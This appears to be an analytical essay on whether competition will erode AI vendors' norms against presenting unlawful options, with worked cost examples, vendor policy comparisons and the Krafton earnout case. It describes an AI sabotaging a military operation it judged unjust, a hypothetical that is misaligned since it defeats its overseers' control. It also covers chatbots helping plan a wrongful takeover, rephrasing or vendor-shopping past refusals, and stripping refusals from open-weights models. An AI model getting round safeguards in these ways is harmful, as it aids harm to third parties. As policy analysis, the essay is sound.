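# Market pressure toward AI advisers that present every option, including unlawful ones

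## What an AI adviser may withhold, and who else can supply it

People and organisations ask AI models to set out their options and compare them by cost, risk and likely result. An AI system that does this is an AI adviser, and the person or organisation it serves, who makes the decision, is its principal. Most principals reach an AI adviser through a vendor, a company that sells access to a model or to a product built on one. The large vendors limit what their models will produce about breaking the law. These limits are restrictive advisory norms, which are vendor or legal rules that require an AI adviser to withhold some or all unlawful options, or the detail needed to carry them out. An unrestricted adviser lays out every option it can find, lawful or not.

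A principal whose adviser declines all or part of a request can take it to another adviser. If enough principals do so, vendors that keep the norm of withholding unlawful options lose business to vendors that drop it, and the norm may not last. The size of this effect depends on how many principals want such options and on the legal consequences for anyone who sells them.

In the narrow sense, the principal is whoever has the decision to make, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a vendor. *Claude's new constitution* uses "principals" more broadly, for Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models and the end users.

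### Naming, stating consequences, recommending, helping

"Advising on illegal options" can mean any of four acts. An adviser can name an unlawful option and mark it as illegal. It can state the legal consequences, such as the size of the fine and how often the authorities impose it. It can recommend the option over the lawful ones. Or it can help to carry the option out, with a plan, false paperwork or tips on avoiding detection. People who argue about whether AI should "tell clients about illegal options" often have different acts in mind. Someone can consistently favour the first two and oppose the others, and lawyers' professional rules make roughly the same distinction.

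In an invented example, a manufacturer can treat its contaminated waste water for $3m a year, or discharge it illegally into a river and run a 20% chance each year of an $8m penalty. The expected cost of discharging is 0.20 × $8m = $1.6m a year. If the manufacturer asks an AI adviser for the cheapest way to deal with the waste, the answer depends on how much the adviser withholds.

| The adviser goes as far as | The reply contains |
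|---|---|
| Lawful options only | Treatment at $3m a year, perhaps with cheaper lawful methods |
| Naming | Treatment at $3m, and discharge into the river, marked as illegal, with no figures |
| Stating consequences | Both options, plus the $8m penalty and the 20% chance of incurring it |
| Recommending | All of that, plus a ranking that puts discharge first because its expected cost is $1.6m |
| Helping | All of that, plus a plan for discharging the waste and hiding it from inspectors |

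A manufacturer that counts only money will compare the adviser that offered only treatment with the one that recommended discharge, and conclude that the restricted adviser costs it $3m − $1.6m = $1.4m a year. This perceived loss could drive a principal to switch advisers.

The $1.4m saving is correctly calculated, but it is an average over many years. In any single year, the manufacturer either saves the full $3m or, with a one-in-five chance, ends up $5m worse off than if it had paid for treatment. The average is little use to a firm that an $8m penalty would bankrupt. The average saving also disappears if the chance of a penalty reaches 37.5%, or if clean-up costs and lost contracts add $7m to the penalty, bringing the total loss to $15m. The calculation leaves out the risk of prison for the directors and the harm to people living downstream.

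What the adviser contributed also matters. Any factory manager already knows that the river is there, so naming the option is worth almost nothing. The figures are worth more, and the plan may be worth most. If the plan halved the chance of a penalty to 10%, the expected cost of discharging would fall to $0.8m and the gap would widen to $2.2m. With an obscure option, such as an odd tax structure, naming it might be most of the value. A norm that blocks only help therefore costs the principal a different amount from one that also blocks naming the option, and both amounts vary with the problem.

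Stating consequences has the least predictable effect of anything an adviser might do. A manufacturer that had guessed at a 5% chance of a penalty would expect discharging its waste to cost $0.4m, and learning the true figure would deter it. One that had feared a 50% chance would expect a cost of $4m and treat its waste, but the same accurate figure would tempt it to discharge. A statement of consequences also combines the size of the penalty, which is a matter of law that anyone may look up, with the chance of incurring it, which depends on inspectors and is much closer to what a firm needs to plan an unlawful discharge.

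### What the vendors' published rules cover

Vendors publish usage policies, which bind customers and cover what they may do with the product, and behaviour documents, which describe what the model should produce. A manufacturer that asks about discharging waste illegally but then pays to treat it has broken no law, so a usage policy that bans illegal use doesn't settle whether the model should have answered.

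The *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, requires the model to refuse when a user asks it to facilitate illicit behaviour. The model may not give guidance, instructions or actionable steps, improve a plan that the user supplies, or encourage or promote such behaviour. It may give neutral facts about the illicit nature of an act and its possible consequences, and it may suggest alternatives. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline to help with the forgery and offer help with appealing the insurer's decision.

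Of the four acts, the rule permits stating consequences and forbids recommending and helping. Naming is less clear, since OpenAI doesn't say whether the model should volunteer an unlawful option that nobody asked about. Where information has both harmful and legitimate uses, OpenAI wants neutral facts without "calculations, or strategic insights that could amplify the risk of harm". On a plain reading, the model could state the $8m penalty in the waste example but probably not the $1.6m expected cost, even though a principal who knows the odds could get the second figure from the first with one multiplication.

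The model's answer depends heavily on how the principal phrases the request. The model should refuse a user who indicates illicit intent, even if it would give the same information in another context, and assume good intentions when the intent is unclear. It should never question users about their intent to decide whether to refuse. So it should give a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods a list without detailed instructions, but refuse someone who asks how to get away with shoplifting. OpenAI admits that the shopkeeper's list can help a thief, and treats this as human misuse to be handled by its usage policies. A careful principal may therefore find it easier to reword the question than to change vendors.

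Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models cannot switch off its rule on illicit behaviour, because OpenAI places the rule at the "root" level, above any instruction from a developer or user. Yet OpenAI generally gives developers wide latitude over how their products behave, because it expects competition to discourage excessive restrictions. Developers who restrict end users too heavily, it says, "will be less competitive in an open market".

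The *Model Spec* text dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and similar matters, not illicit behaviour. OpenAI says in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect it, so the document describes intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from using its services for "illicit activities, goods, or services".

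Anthropic's rule for customers is equally broad. Its *Usage Policy* bars them from using its products to violate any applicable law. The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic relies less on listed rules to govern the model's own behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* describes the benefits of clear rules, including predictability and resistance to manipulation, and then their drawbacks. It says Anthropic wants Claude to have the values and wisdom to behave well across all circumstances. A principal cannot easily work out from such a document where Claude would stop on the waste question.

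Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars users from generating content that facilitates illegal activities. Search Engine Journal's *Google Refreshes Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* reported that Google allows exceptions in certain cases. According to Google's help page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, automated systems and human reviewers look for attempts to generate content for illegal activity.

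xAI, the developer of the Grok models, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) opens with the aim of maximising users' control over the service, within the law and in a way that is "responsible and safe for humanity". Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* for consumers, nobody may use the service to engage in illegal activity, to help another person engage in it or to promote it.

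All four companies' written policies forbid illegal use, though perhaps largely by choice. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 version, objects to a rule, then listed under complying with applicable laws, that the model should not promote or facilitate illegal activity. It suggests, half as a question, that this "is not the law, at least in the United States". If that is right, a vendor that stays silent about the river is mostly following its own rule, which it could change at any time.

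### Lawful uses that a vendor forbids

Vendors also forbid many legal uses. Anthropic bans weapons design, which arms manufacturers do lawfully. It also bans erotic chat and tracking people without their consent, even in police investigations. OpenAI bans political campaigning, lobbying and real-money gambling, all legal in many places. Vendors base these bans on their views of harm, their own reputations or what their models do badly, and the bans have little to do with whether an adviser should mention a crime.

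The vendors treat these bans as more negotiable. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for some government customers to fit their public mission and "legal authorities", and it lets security and life-science researchers apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to approved partners. Its main example is national security work, but even there it prohibits using its tools to evade legal obligations.

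Much of the public dispute over AI restrictions is about bans of this sort. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), a change record from February, describes the best-known case. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. They disagreed over whether a vendor may forbid uses that a government customer considers lawful, not over whether an AI should list unlawful options.

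The two kinds of customer also shop differently. A lobbying firm that OpenAI turns away can approach another vendor openly, sign a contract and enter the cost in its accounts. A manufacturer that wants a plan for illegal discharge has strong reason to keep its search quiet, and a vendor that advertised such plans would draw the attention of prosecutors as well as customers. A customer leaving over a ban on lawful use is good evidence that restrictions can lose a vendor business, but weak evidence that principals want unlawful options.

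### Three other sources of supply

The simplest alternative for a refused principal is to switch to a more permissive vendor, which can take no more than a new account and keeps the convenience of a hosted product. The four large vendors have very similar written rules on illegality, so any difference will lie mainly in how their models behave. Grok is the obvious candidate. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) describes it as a tool that "positions itself as less restrained than its competition". That report concerned sexualised images of minors, which Grok produced in apparent violation of its developer's policy, so it is evidence that a written ban can fail in practice but not that Grok gives franker business advice.

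Another source is a fine-tuned variant, a version of a model that someone has trained further, which can make it more or less restrictive. A company might commission a variant for its own industry or use one from which someone else has already removed the refusals. Vendors try to control such variants by contract. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers a set of medical models, extends the ban on facilitating illegal activity to "Model Derivatives". OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict the use of their models' outputs to train other models. OpenAI's reason is that such training "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over", so a rival could in principle copy much of an adviser's skill without copying its restrictions.

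The last source is an open-weights model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run privately and alter. OpenAI itself supplies two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it released in August 2025 for teams that want to run and customise models on their own infrastructure. The category overlaps with fine-tuned variants, since open weights are the easiest to fine-tune. Running a model privately removes the vendor's supervision. Anthropic can warn a customer, slow down its access or close its account only because the customer's requests pass through Anthropic's systems. If the manufacturer runs a model on its own servers, no vendor receives its requests. The developer may have trained the model to refuse, and may have attached licence terms, but the manufacturer can train the refusals away without a vendor seeing. No vendor will have a record of when the manufacturer asked about the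 river either, and a firm weighing an $8m penalty may care more about that than about getting a better answer.

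## The view that competition will remove the restrictions

A manufacturer that runs its own model can ask it for unlawful options without anyone's permission. People who expect the norm of withholding such options to collapse argue from this that clients can go elsewhere, so vendors lose money by refusing them. *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more general claim that companies that don't give customers what they want usually lose out to those that do. Its author sees no reason for AI companies to be different.

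*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, applies similar reasoning to lawbreaking. It compares AI agents that refuse to break the law with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and treat the law purely as a risk to manage. It argues that "every inherent law-following constraint is a tax on the principal's goals". Developers have less reason to build agents that customers find less useful, so the article expects "healthy demand" for henchmen if they are on sale and the law does little to discourage them. The article is about agents that act, but restrictions on an adviser that only talks can hinder its client's goals in the same way, and in the waste example they cost the client $1.4m a year.

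The article offers this forecast as a reason to regulate. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) also state the argument, in order to answer it. They think an AI system's settled dispositions will matter a great deal, and they see the main objection as the claim that competition will eliminate whatever dispositions developers choose today.

### How misconduct spreads among people who dislike it

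The prediction doesn't require greedy vendors. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explained how a disreputable practice can spread through an industry even when every owner would rather avoid it. He assumes that owners value ethical conduct and, as with most things people buy, choose more of it when they are richer. If one firm cuts its costs by a method that others consider wrong, such as hiring children, it can lower its prices. The other firms have to match those prices, so their owners' incomes fall and they become less willing to give up profit to act ethically. Some of them adopt the method too, and where competition is fierce enough, any firm that doesn't will close.

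Suppose the manufacturer in the waste example earns $4m a year after paying for treatment. Discharging its waste would raise that to an expected $5.4m, so obeying the law costs it 26% of what it could earn. A rival then discharges its own waste and cuts its prices, and matching those prices costs the manufacturer $1.4m a year. It can now earn $2.6m lawfully or an expected $4m unlawfully, so obeying the law costs it 35% of what it could earn. The owner is no less scrupulous but has more use for an unrestricted adviser. Competition among principals can therefore raise demand for unlawful options before any vendor changes its rules.

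Secrecy makes it easier for competition to remove the restrictions. Shleifer distinguishes two kinds of bribe. A firm that has to bribe an official for a permit it was already entitled to has higher costs and a reason to complain. When a bribe cuts the firm's tax bill, the firm and the official both gain, so neither will report it. Advice on illegal discharge is more like the tax bribe, since the people downstream never see the conversation.

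The comparison fits vendors less closely, because the disreputable practice cuts costs in four of Shleifer's five examples, while a vendor that drops a restriction mainly gains revenue. Such a vendor is closer to his fifth example, universities that take on commercial work. The money helps them compete for staff and students, so their rivals feel obliged to do the same. A permissive vendor could likewise spend its extra income on researchers and computing power.

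Shleifer doubts that appeals to conscience can stop this where firms have no profit to spare. Protests could influence Nike because its brand earned it extra profit, which an unknown subcontractor doesn't have. He also doubts that regulation will work well, especially where enforcement is weak. He is more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer societies pay more for ethical behaviour. That prospect does little to help a vendor that is losing clients now.

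His paper is theoretical, with illustrations, and other theorists disagree with its general message. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) show that intense competition does not necessarily crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge their actions by their consequences. The exceptions are highly ethical suppliers and non-profits, whose standards competition may lower. A vendor that withholds more than the law requires, on principle, seems to fit this exception.

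### Shopping for a better answer

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modelled a market in which customers can reject an unwelcome answer. A company that wants to sell an investment, the issuer, asks a credit rating agency to grade it, and events run in this order:

1. The agency posts its fee.
2. It receives a private, imperfect signal of whether the investment is good or bad, and proposes a rating.
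3. The issuer sees the rating and decides whether to buy it. If the issuer declines, the agency earns no fee and investors never see the rating.
4. The issuer sets a price and investors decide how much to buy.
5. The investment pays out or defaults.

No issuer buys a bad rating, because it would only lower the price of the investment. An agency that receives a bad signal about an investment can therefore report it and earn nothing, or offer a good rating and collect the fee. Lying damages the agency's reputation only if the investment later defaults. The expected cost of lying is *e* × *p* × *R*, where *e* is the chance that the signal is right, *p* is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and *R* is the value of the agency's reputation in future profit. The agency inflates the rating whenever the fee is higher than this cost. If the signal is right 90% of the time, bad investments default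 20% of the time, and the reputation is worth $10m, the agency would lie for any fee above $1.8m.

In the model, an agency gains less from lying when it has a competitor, because a second good rating adds less to the price than the first. Competition does harm by letting issuers shop for ratings. Suppose two agencies are honest and each mistakes a bad investment for a good one 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, an issuer with a bad investment has a 19% chance of getting at least one good rating, and it can publish only that one. Bolton and colleagues find that two truthful agencies serve the market less well than one truthful agency, though better than one that inflates its ratings.

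Principals can shop for AI advice in the same way, with very little effort. If five vendors each refuse a question nine times in ten, independently, a principal that asks all five has a 41% chance of getting an answer even though no vendor has relaxed its rules. In practice, the chance is lower because the vendors' written rules are so similar that their refusals will overlap. Rewording the question between attempts raises it again.

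The parallel is weaker on payment. AI vendors mostly charge by subscription or by the amount of text, so they don't lose a fee each time a model refuses. This resembles a reform that Bolton and colleagues examined, in which New York's attorney general got the three main rating agencies to charge issuers upfront, whatever the rating. In their model, the reform removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings but leaves issuers free to shop around. A vendor whose model refuses requests loses money later, if clients decide not to renew because of it.

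An issuer also buys an inflated rating only because some investors will take it at face value, and an agency that misleads those investors loses the standing that made its ratings valuable. A manufacturer can use a discharge plan without anyone else believing in it. If the plan works, the manufacturer is satisfied, and only the public or the authorities can threaten the vendor's reputation.

### Leaving, copying and entering

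*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) treats illegal leniency as a form of quality, since customers value it and firms can compete to supply it. The paper studies vehicle-emissions tests and finds that garages with more competitors passed more cars. It describes customers leaving strict firms, firms matching their lax rivals, and new firms using leniency to enter the market. A norm of restricting what AI advisers present could erode in any of these ways.

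Customers leave more readily when switching is easy. In *The Devolution of the Legal Profession*, Gilson (1990) asked why clients ever let lawyers refuse to file lawsuits meant only to impose costs on a competitor. A lawyer who refuses acts as a gatekeeper, a private party who can prevent wrongdoing by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs. Gilson argues that clients accepted this because changing lawyers was hard. The old firm knew the client's business, and the client had learned over many cases how good the firm was, which is hard to judge from a single verdict. This gave the lawyer enough market power to refuse. Gilson admits to having no reliable data that lawyers ever played this role widely, so the argument is best read as describing the conditions under which refusal can last.

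AI vendors seem to have less of this protection. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found frequent turnover among the leading models in usage data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure. It also found that the share of firms using several models rose over time, though most firms still concentrate on one. But an AI adviser that has spent a year reading a company's files could become as hard to replace as Gilson's lawyer.

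A principal may not need to switch advisers to get an unlawful option. It can keep its usual adviser for ordinary work and take one awkward question elsewhere. The vendor then loses almost no revenue and has little reason to change its rules. The norm would remain in place, but it would not keep the option from anyone determined to have it.

A vendor can start copying its rivals' permissiveness as soon as it believes they are gaining from it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. The participants were not running companies, and the unsafe choice brought speed rather than customers, but the result fits the idea that a trailing vendor will be the first to loosen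 its rules. Restrictions may also weaken without a decision by management, since models trained to win over simulated audiences became less truthful in the experiments reported in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025).

MacAskill and Davidson imagine a political version of the same pressure. In one of their scenarios, an AI system sabotages a military operation that it judges unjust. The president accuses its developer of building an ideological weapon, and the armed forces turn to a competitor's model that simply follows instructions. Other developers would probably conclude that a model that resists orders could lose them customers.

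Bennett and colleagues expected new firms to be especially lenient because, with few customers and poor odds of survival, they have less to lose. Entrants did lead the move toward leniency in the market they studied. Prices there were restricted, so a new garage couldn't win customers with a discount. New AI developers can compete on price, and Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed models of the same intelligence. But a low price does little to distinguish one cheap model from another, while willingness to answer might. An entrant can also be a person who removes the refusals from an open-weights model, posts the result, and has no corporate clients to reassure.

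### When a principal switches and a vendor gives way

A principal will switch to an unrestricted adviser if

*V* > *Q* + *S* + *L*

where *V* is the value it puts on the options its current adviser withholds, *Q* is what it loses if the new adviser is worse at everything else, *S* is the cost of switching and *L* is the added legal risk. *V* measures the value of the advice, not the profit from the crime. For the manufacturer, that is the $0.8m a year it would save with a plan that halved the chance of a penalty.

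Suppose the unrestricted adviser is a weaker model whose poorer advice on other matters would cost the manufacturer $0.3m a year (*Q*). Moving to it would cost $0.1m (*S*), and a record of having sought out such an adviser would add $0.2m in expected penalties. The total is $0.6m, which is less than the advice is worth, so the manufacturer switches. If it uses the new adviser only for this question, *Q* and *S* fall almost to zero, and the advice has to be worth only a little over $0.2m.

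The vendor has its own sum to do. It keeps the norm if

margin lost from leavers ≤ margin kept from clients who want restraint + liability avoided

A vendor might have 1,000 clients, each worth a margin of $20,000 a year. The norm drives some clients away but keeps others who would leave if the vendor dropped it. Permissive rivals lower *Q* and *S* for every client at once, so more clients leave.

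| | Few permissive rivals | Many permissive rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who leave because of the norm | 6% | 15% |
| Margin lost | $1.2m | $3.0m |
| Clients who stay because of the norm | 4% | 4% |
| Margin kept | $0.8m | $0.8m |
| Liability the norm must avoid to be worth keeping | $0.4m | $2.2m |

Each further percentage point of leavers raises the threshold by $0.2m, so one vendor's decision to drop the norm can give others a reason to drop it. In a hypothetical market of three vendors of this size, the norm avoids $0.3m, $0.8m and $2m of liability a year respectively. At 6% leavers the threshold is $0.4m, so the first vendor drops the norm, while the other two have good commercial reasons to keep it. If the first vendor's decision raises leavers at the other two to 9%, their threshold becomes $1m and the second vendor drops the norm. The third vendor then has two permissive rivals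 and loses 15%, which raises its threshold to $2.2m, so it drops the norm too.

This collapse depends on the assumption that clients who want restraint have no effect once their vendor abandons it. Suppose instead that the 40 such clients at the first vendor to drop the norm moved in equal numbers to the other two. Each of those vendors would gain $0.4m of margin that depended on keeping the norm. The threshold at 9% leavers would then be $0.6m, and both would keep the norm. The market would segment, with a lasting split between restricted and permissive vendors.

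### What the prediction needs

The argument fails if few principals want the withheld options badly enough to switch vendors. With 3% leaving and 4% staying because of the norm, the vendor in the table would keep the norm even if it avoided no liability. *Law-Following AI* accepts that most people would prefer not to employ AI henchmen, but suggests that many might not mind an agent that cuts a few legal corners. It does not measure either group. MacAskill and Davidson point out that an adviser's scruples may mildly annoy a client but not enough to make them leave. They also think public expectations could develop in different ways. People used to AI systems with ethical commitments might be horrified by one without them, while people who come to see AI as an extension of their own will might resent any refusal.

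Clients also need a good permissive model to switch to. If the best restricted model is far ahead of every permissive one, *Q* will outweigh *V* for most clients. *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* concedes that the high fixed costs of AI could leave a few large firms that are hard to displace, and MacAskill and Davidson think there might be only one leading company at the crucial time. Such a company, like Nike and unlike the subcontractor, would have profits it could spend on its principles.

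For competition to remove the restrictions, liability must also be small. In the table, a 2% yearly chance of a $20m judgment would be enough to preserve the norm while permissive rivals are few, but an 11% chance would be needed once they are common. A vendor whose model mentions that some firms discharge waste illegally risks much less than one whose model writes a plan for doing so and the false inspection records. Vendors under pressure would therefore probably start naming unlawful options long before they sold help in carrying them out.

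## The view that most principals will pay for lawful advice

In the worked example where vendors dropped the norm one after another, only 4% of each vendor's clients stayed because of it. That figure was invented, and anyone who thinks most clients will pay for lawful advice would call it far too low. At 15%, a vendor facing many permissive rivals would keep as much margin because of the norm as it lost, even if the norm avoided no liability. The best reason to expect a higher figure is that, in an organisation, the person who chooses the AI adviser is often not the person who asks it questions.

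### The buyer and the user

The waste example treated the manufacturer as a single person, but a real manufacturer has a plant manager with a budget and a legal department that deals with inspectors. A manager who avoids the $3m treatment bill looks good this year and may have changed jobs by the time anyone tests the river. The company, not the manager, pays the $8m penalty. The lawyers get no credit for the saving and have to do most of the work if the company is caught, so if they help to choose its AI adviser, they will want one that doesn't write unlawful discharge plans for plant managers.

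An organisation's buyer also chooses for all its staff. A principal acting alone can judge whether it would handle an unlawful option carefully, but a general counsel who gives 2,000 employees access to an adviser does not know who will ask what. For an organisation, *V* in the switching condition is the combined value of what all its staff would do with the withheld options, and it can be negative.

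Suppose five of the 2,000 employees would act on an unlawful suggestion each year. Each act saves the company $50,000 on average but carries a 20% chance of a $600,000 loss, an expected cost of $120,000. Then

*V* = 5 × ($50,000 − $120,000) = −$350,000 a year

The company would pay up to $350,000 a year to keep those options away from its staff. It has to subtract the cost of over-refusals, in which the adviser declines lawful, harmless requests. If these waste two hours of each employee's time a year, at $50 an hour, they cost $200,000, and the restricted adviser is still worth $150,000 more than the unrestricted one. But if each unlawful act saved $130,000, *V* would be positive, and a company that counted only money would want the options. The argument therefore holds only if unlawful acts by staff lose money on average, which is plausible for an employee's hasty idea about invoices but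 less so for a scheme that senior managers have thought through.

Lawyers already advise companies to put the legal department in charge of such choices. *Client Insight* (October 2026), from the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, recommends that companies involve counsel before using AI on a legal matter, so that counsel can identify the permitted tool, data and workflow. It also recommends training for founders, executives and board members. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025), a post about the security risks of AI agents, likewise calls for legal, compliance and human resources staff to have a say in how a business uses AI.

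A sole trader is both the buyer and the user, so nobody else in the business will object if they pick an unrestricted adviser. The case for restraint is therefore strongest for large organisations, though it weakens near the top, where the user can overrule the buyer.

### Why the market might split

Each vendor that drops the norm against presenting unlawful options makes it easier for other vendors' clients to leave. But it can attract only clients who want those options. Once they have moved, the next vendor to drop the norm has to share them with the first, and it loses its clients who want only lawful advice.

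Take four vendors of equal size and 1,000 clients, of whom 300 want an unrestricted adviser and 700 want a restricted one. At first all four vendors are restricted and each has 250 clients. If clients move freely, the numbers change like this:

| Permissive vendors | Clients of each permissive vendor | Clients of each restricted vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 250 |
| 1 | 300 | 233 |
| 2 | 150 | 350 |

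The first vendor to drop the norm goes from 250 clients to 300. A second would fall from 233 to 150, so the three remaining vendors keep the norm. The market is segmented, and neither kind of adviser drives out the other. If only 200 clients wanted an unrestricted adviser, even the first vendor would lose 50 clients by dropping the norm.

The example leaves out clients who don't care either way. They will probably buy the best or cheapest model, and if there are enough of them, a good permissive model could take most of the market without anyone wanting it to be permissive. Restricted vendors would then need better models, or buyers who insist on restraint.

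Buyers must also be able to tell the two kinds of adviser apart. The large vendors' written rules won't help much, so a legal department would have to test the models and retest them as they change. A single vendor could serve both groups by letting each customer's administrator choose how much the adviser withholds. OpenAI doesn't allow this for illicit behaviour, but a rival might.

Segmentation helps vendors that want to keep the norm. It does less to protect people who live downstream of a factory, because the firms most inclined to discharge their waste will pick the permissive advisers.

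### What Microsoft offers, and what buyers ask for

Microsoft is selling organisations AI with a form of restraint. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* promises advanced AI that stays "grounded and controllable". In September 2026 the company published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

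Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related argument in October. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, he compared an advanced model to a powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Security departments should be easy to persuade, because companies already limit what a finance director can do alone.

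Both proposals mainly protect a company from its AI. But a plant manager who asks for an unlawful discharge plan is an employee misusing an obedient model, and perfect human control of the model would not stop him. The rule about failing a task comes closer to addressing this problem. If the rules include the law, an agent told to halve the cost of waste treatment would have to report failure instead of illegally discharging waste at night. However, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft is evidence of what Microsoft thinks customers want, but there are no sales yet to show whether Microsoft is right.

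Executives' most publicly voiced worry in 2026 has been about their own secrets. In July, Nolan (2026) reported complaints that AI developers were gaining too much access to what their customers know, in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*. According to Petri's *Microsoft CEO Warns AI Adoption Could Expose Valuable Enterprise Knowledge*, Nadella told companies that every interaction with an AI system could reveal their expertise. He recommended running AI in private environments and using several models to avoid depending on one provider.

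Nadella's advice that companies protect their trade secrets complicates the view that buyers will pay for restraint. A company that follows his advice will have a private system and several models to consult, which a company with an unlawful plan would also want. If buyers value confidentiality more than restraint, they may choose systems that vendors can't easily supervise, even if they don't intend to escape the norm of lawful advice.

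### Krafton's takeover plan

A case in Delaware's Court of Chancery concerns a chief executive who took a chatbot's advice over that of his staff. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500m, plus an "earnout" of up to $250m that depended on later sales. Once the studio's revenue passed $69.8m, Krafton owed the sellers $3.12 for every further dollar, so it would owe the full $250m at revenue of about $150m. Under the contract, the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill, kept control of its operations, and Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct.

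In May 2025 the studio was preparing to release *Subnautica 2*, the sequel to its most successful game. Krafton's finance team forecast a base-case earnout of $191.8m, about twice the company's $93.5m valuation of the studio. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying it would make him look like a "pushover" and began to consider firing the three men.

Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim on 2 June that dismissing them, even with cause, would probably leave the earnout in place and expose the company to a lawsuit. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger attribute the warning to the legal team in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, but the judge names Park in the opinion. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also replied that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel", and he complained to Park that under this contract Krafton could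 "only be dragged around".

Kim kept asking ChatGPT for advice, and at its suggestion he set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. When he asked what to do if the negotiations failed, ChatGPT produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which he shared with Krafton's head of strategy. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) found that Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month, and she matched three of them to what the company did.

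| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Present the dispute as a matter of quality and fans' trust | Posted a message to fans on the studio's websites, falsely stating that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again |
| Lock down publishing rights on Steam, the main online shop for the studio's PC games | Took control of the studio's Steam access, so that it could not release the game |
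| Prepare materials for a legal defence | Sent the founders a legal letter and collected evidence of Cleveland's film projects |

Negotiations stalled in late June. The head of strategy wrote to Kim that a takeover might be easier, and Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton dismissed all three men. The only reason it gave was that they meant to release the game too early. Once the sellers sued, Krafton objected instead that the founders had scaled back their work and that all three men had downloaded large amounts of company data. Will found that Krafton had long known about the founders' reduced roles and accepted them. She called the downloads wrongful but accepted that the men were trying to protect the studio's work.

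In March 2026 Will ruled, quoting the takeover strategy at length, that Krafton had broken the contract. She reinstated Gill with full control over the game's release and extended the earnout period by 258 days, to 15 September 2026, to replace the time he had lost. The game came out in May and, according to Engadget's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (2026), sold more than 4 million copies, enough to trigger the bonus. The two sides then settled. Krafton agreed to pay bonuses to all the studio's staff, Gill left, and both sides dropped all legal proceedings. Gill said the development team would get "significantly more" than the original deal provided.

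A general counsel could use this story to argue for a more restrained adviser. Krafton tried to avoid a large payment, lost in court, and by Gill's account ended up paying more. But Kim was considering dismissals before he opened ChatGPT, so he might have tried something similar without it.

The Krafton case is weaker evidence about unlawful options than it seems. Krafton committed a breach of contract, not a crime, and vendors' rules against facilitating illegal activity are mostly aimed at crimes and similar offences. A buyer that wanted protection from this kind of advice would need an adviser that went beyond those rules and refused to help with hard bargaining over a contract. Most companies would find such an adviser infuriating, because they routinely pay lawyers for that help.

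Park gave Kim sound advice for free, but he went looking for a different answer. He turned to one of the best-known chatbots in the world, not an unrestricted adviser, and it accurately described the difficulty and then helped him anyway. Because it never refused him, we can't tell from the case whether he would have switched to another adviser. The case does show that having separate buyers and users does little to protect a company when the user is its chief executive.

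### Whether chats with an AI stay private

In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a note on the Krafton case by the law firm Sidley, explains that ChatGPT's advice had no such protection because Kim didn't get it through counsel. Executives may have thought that asking a chatbot was like asking a lawyer.

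A month before the Krafton ruling, Judge Rakoff (2026) considered the question in a criminal case, *United States v. Heppner*. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a former executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150m. After learning he was the target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself, and later gave them to his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home. His lawyers argued that the documents were privileged.

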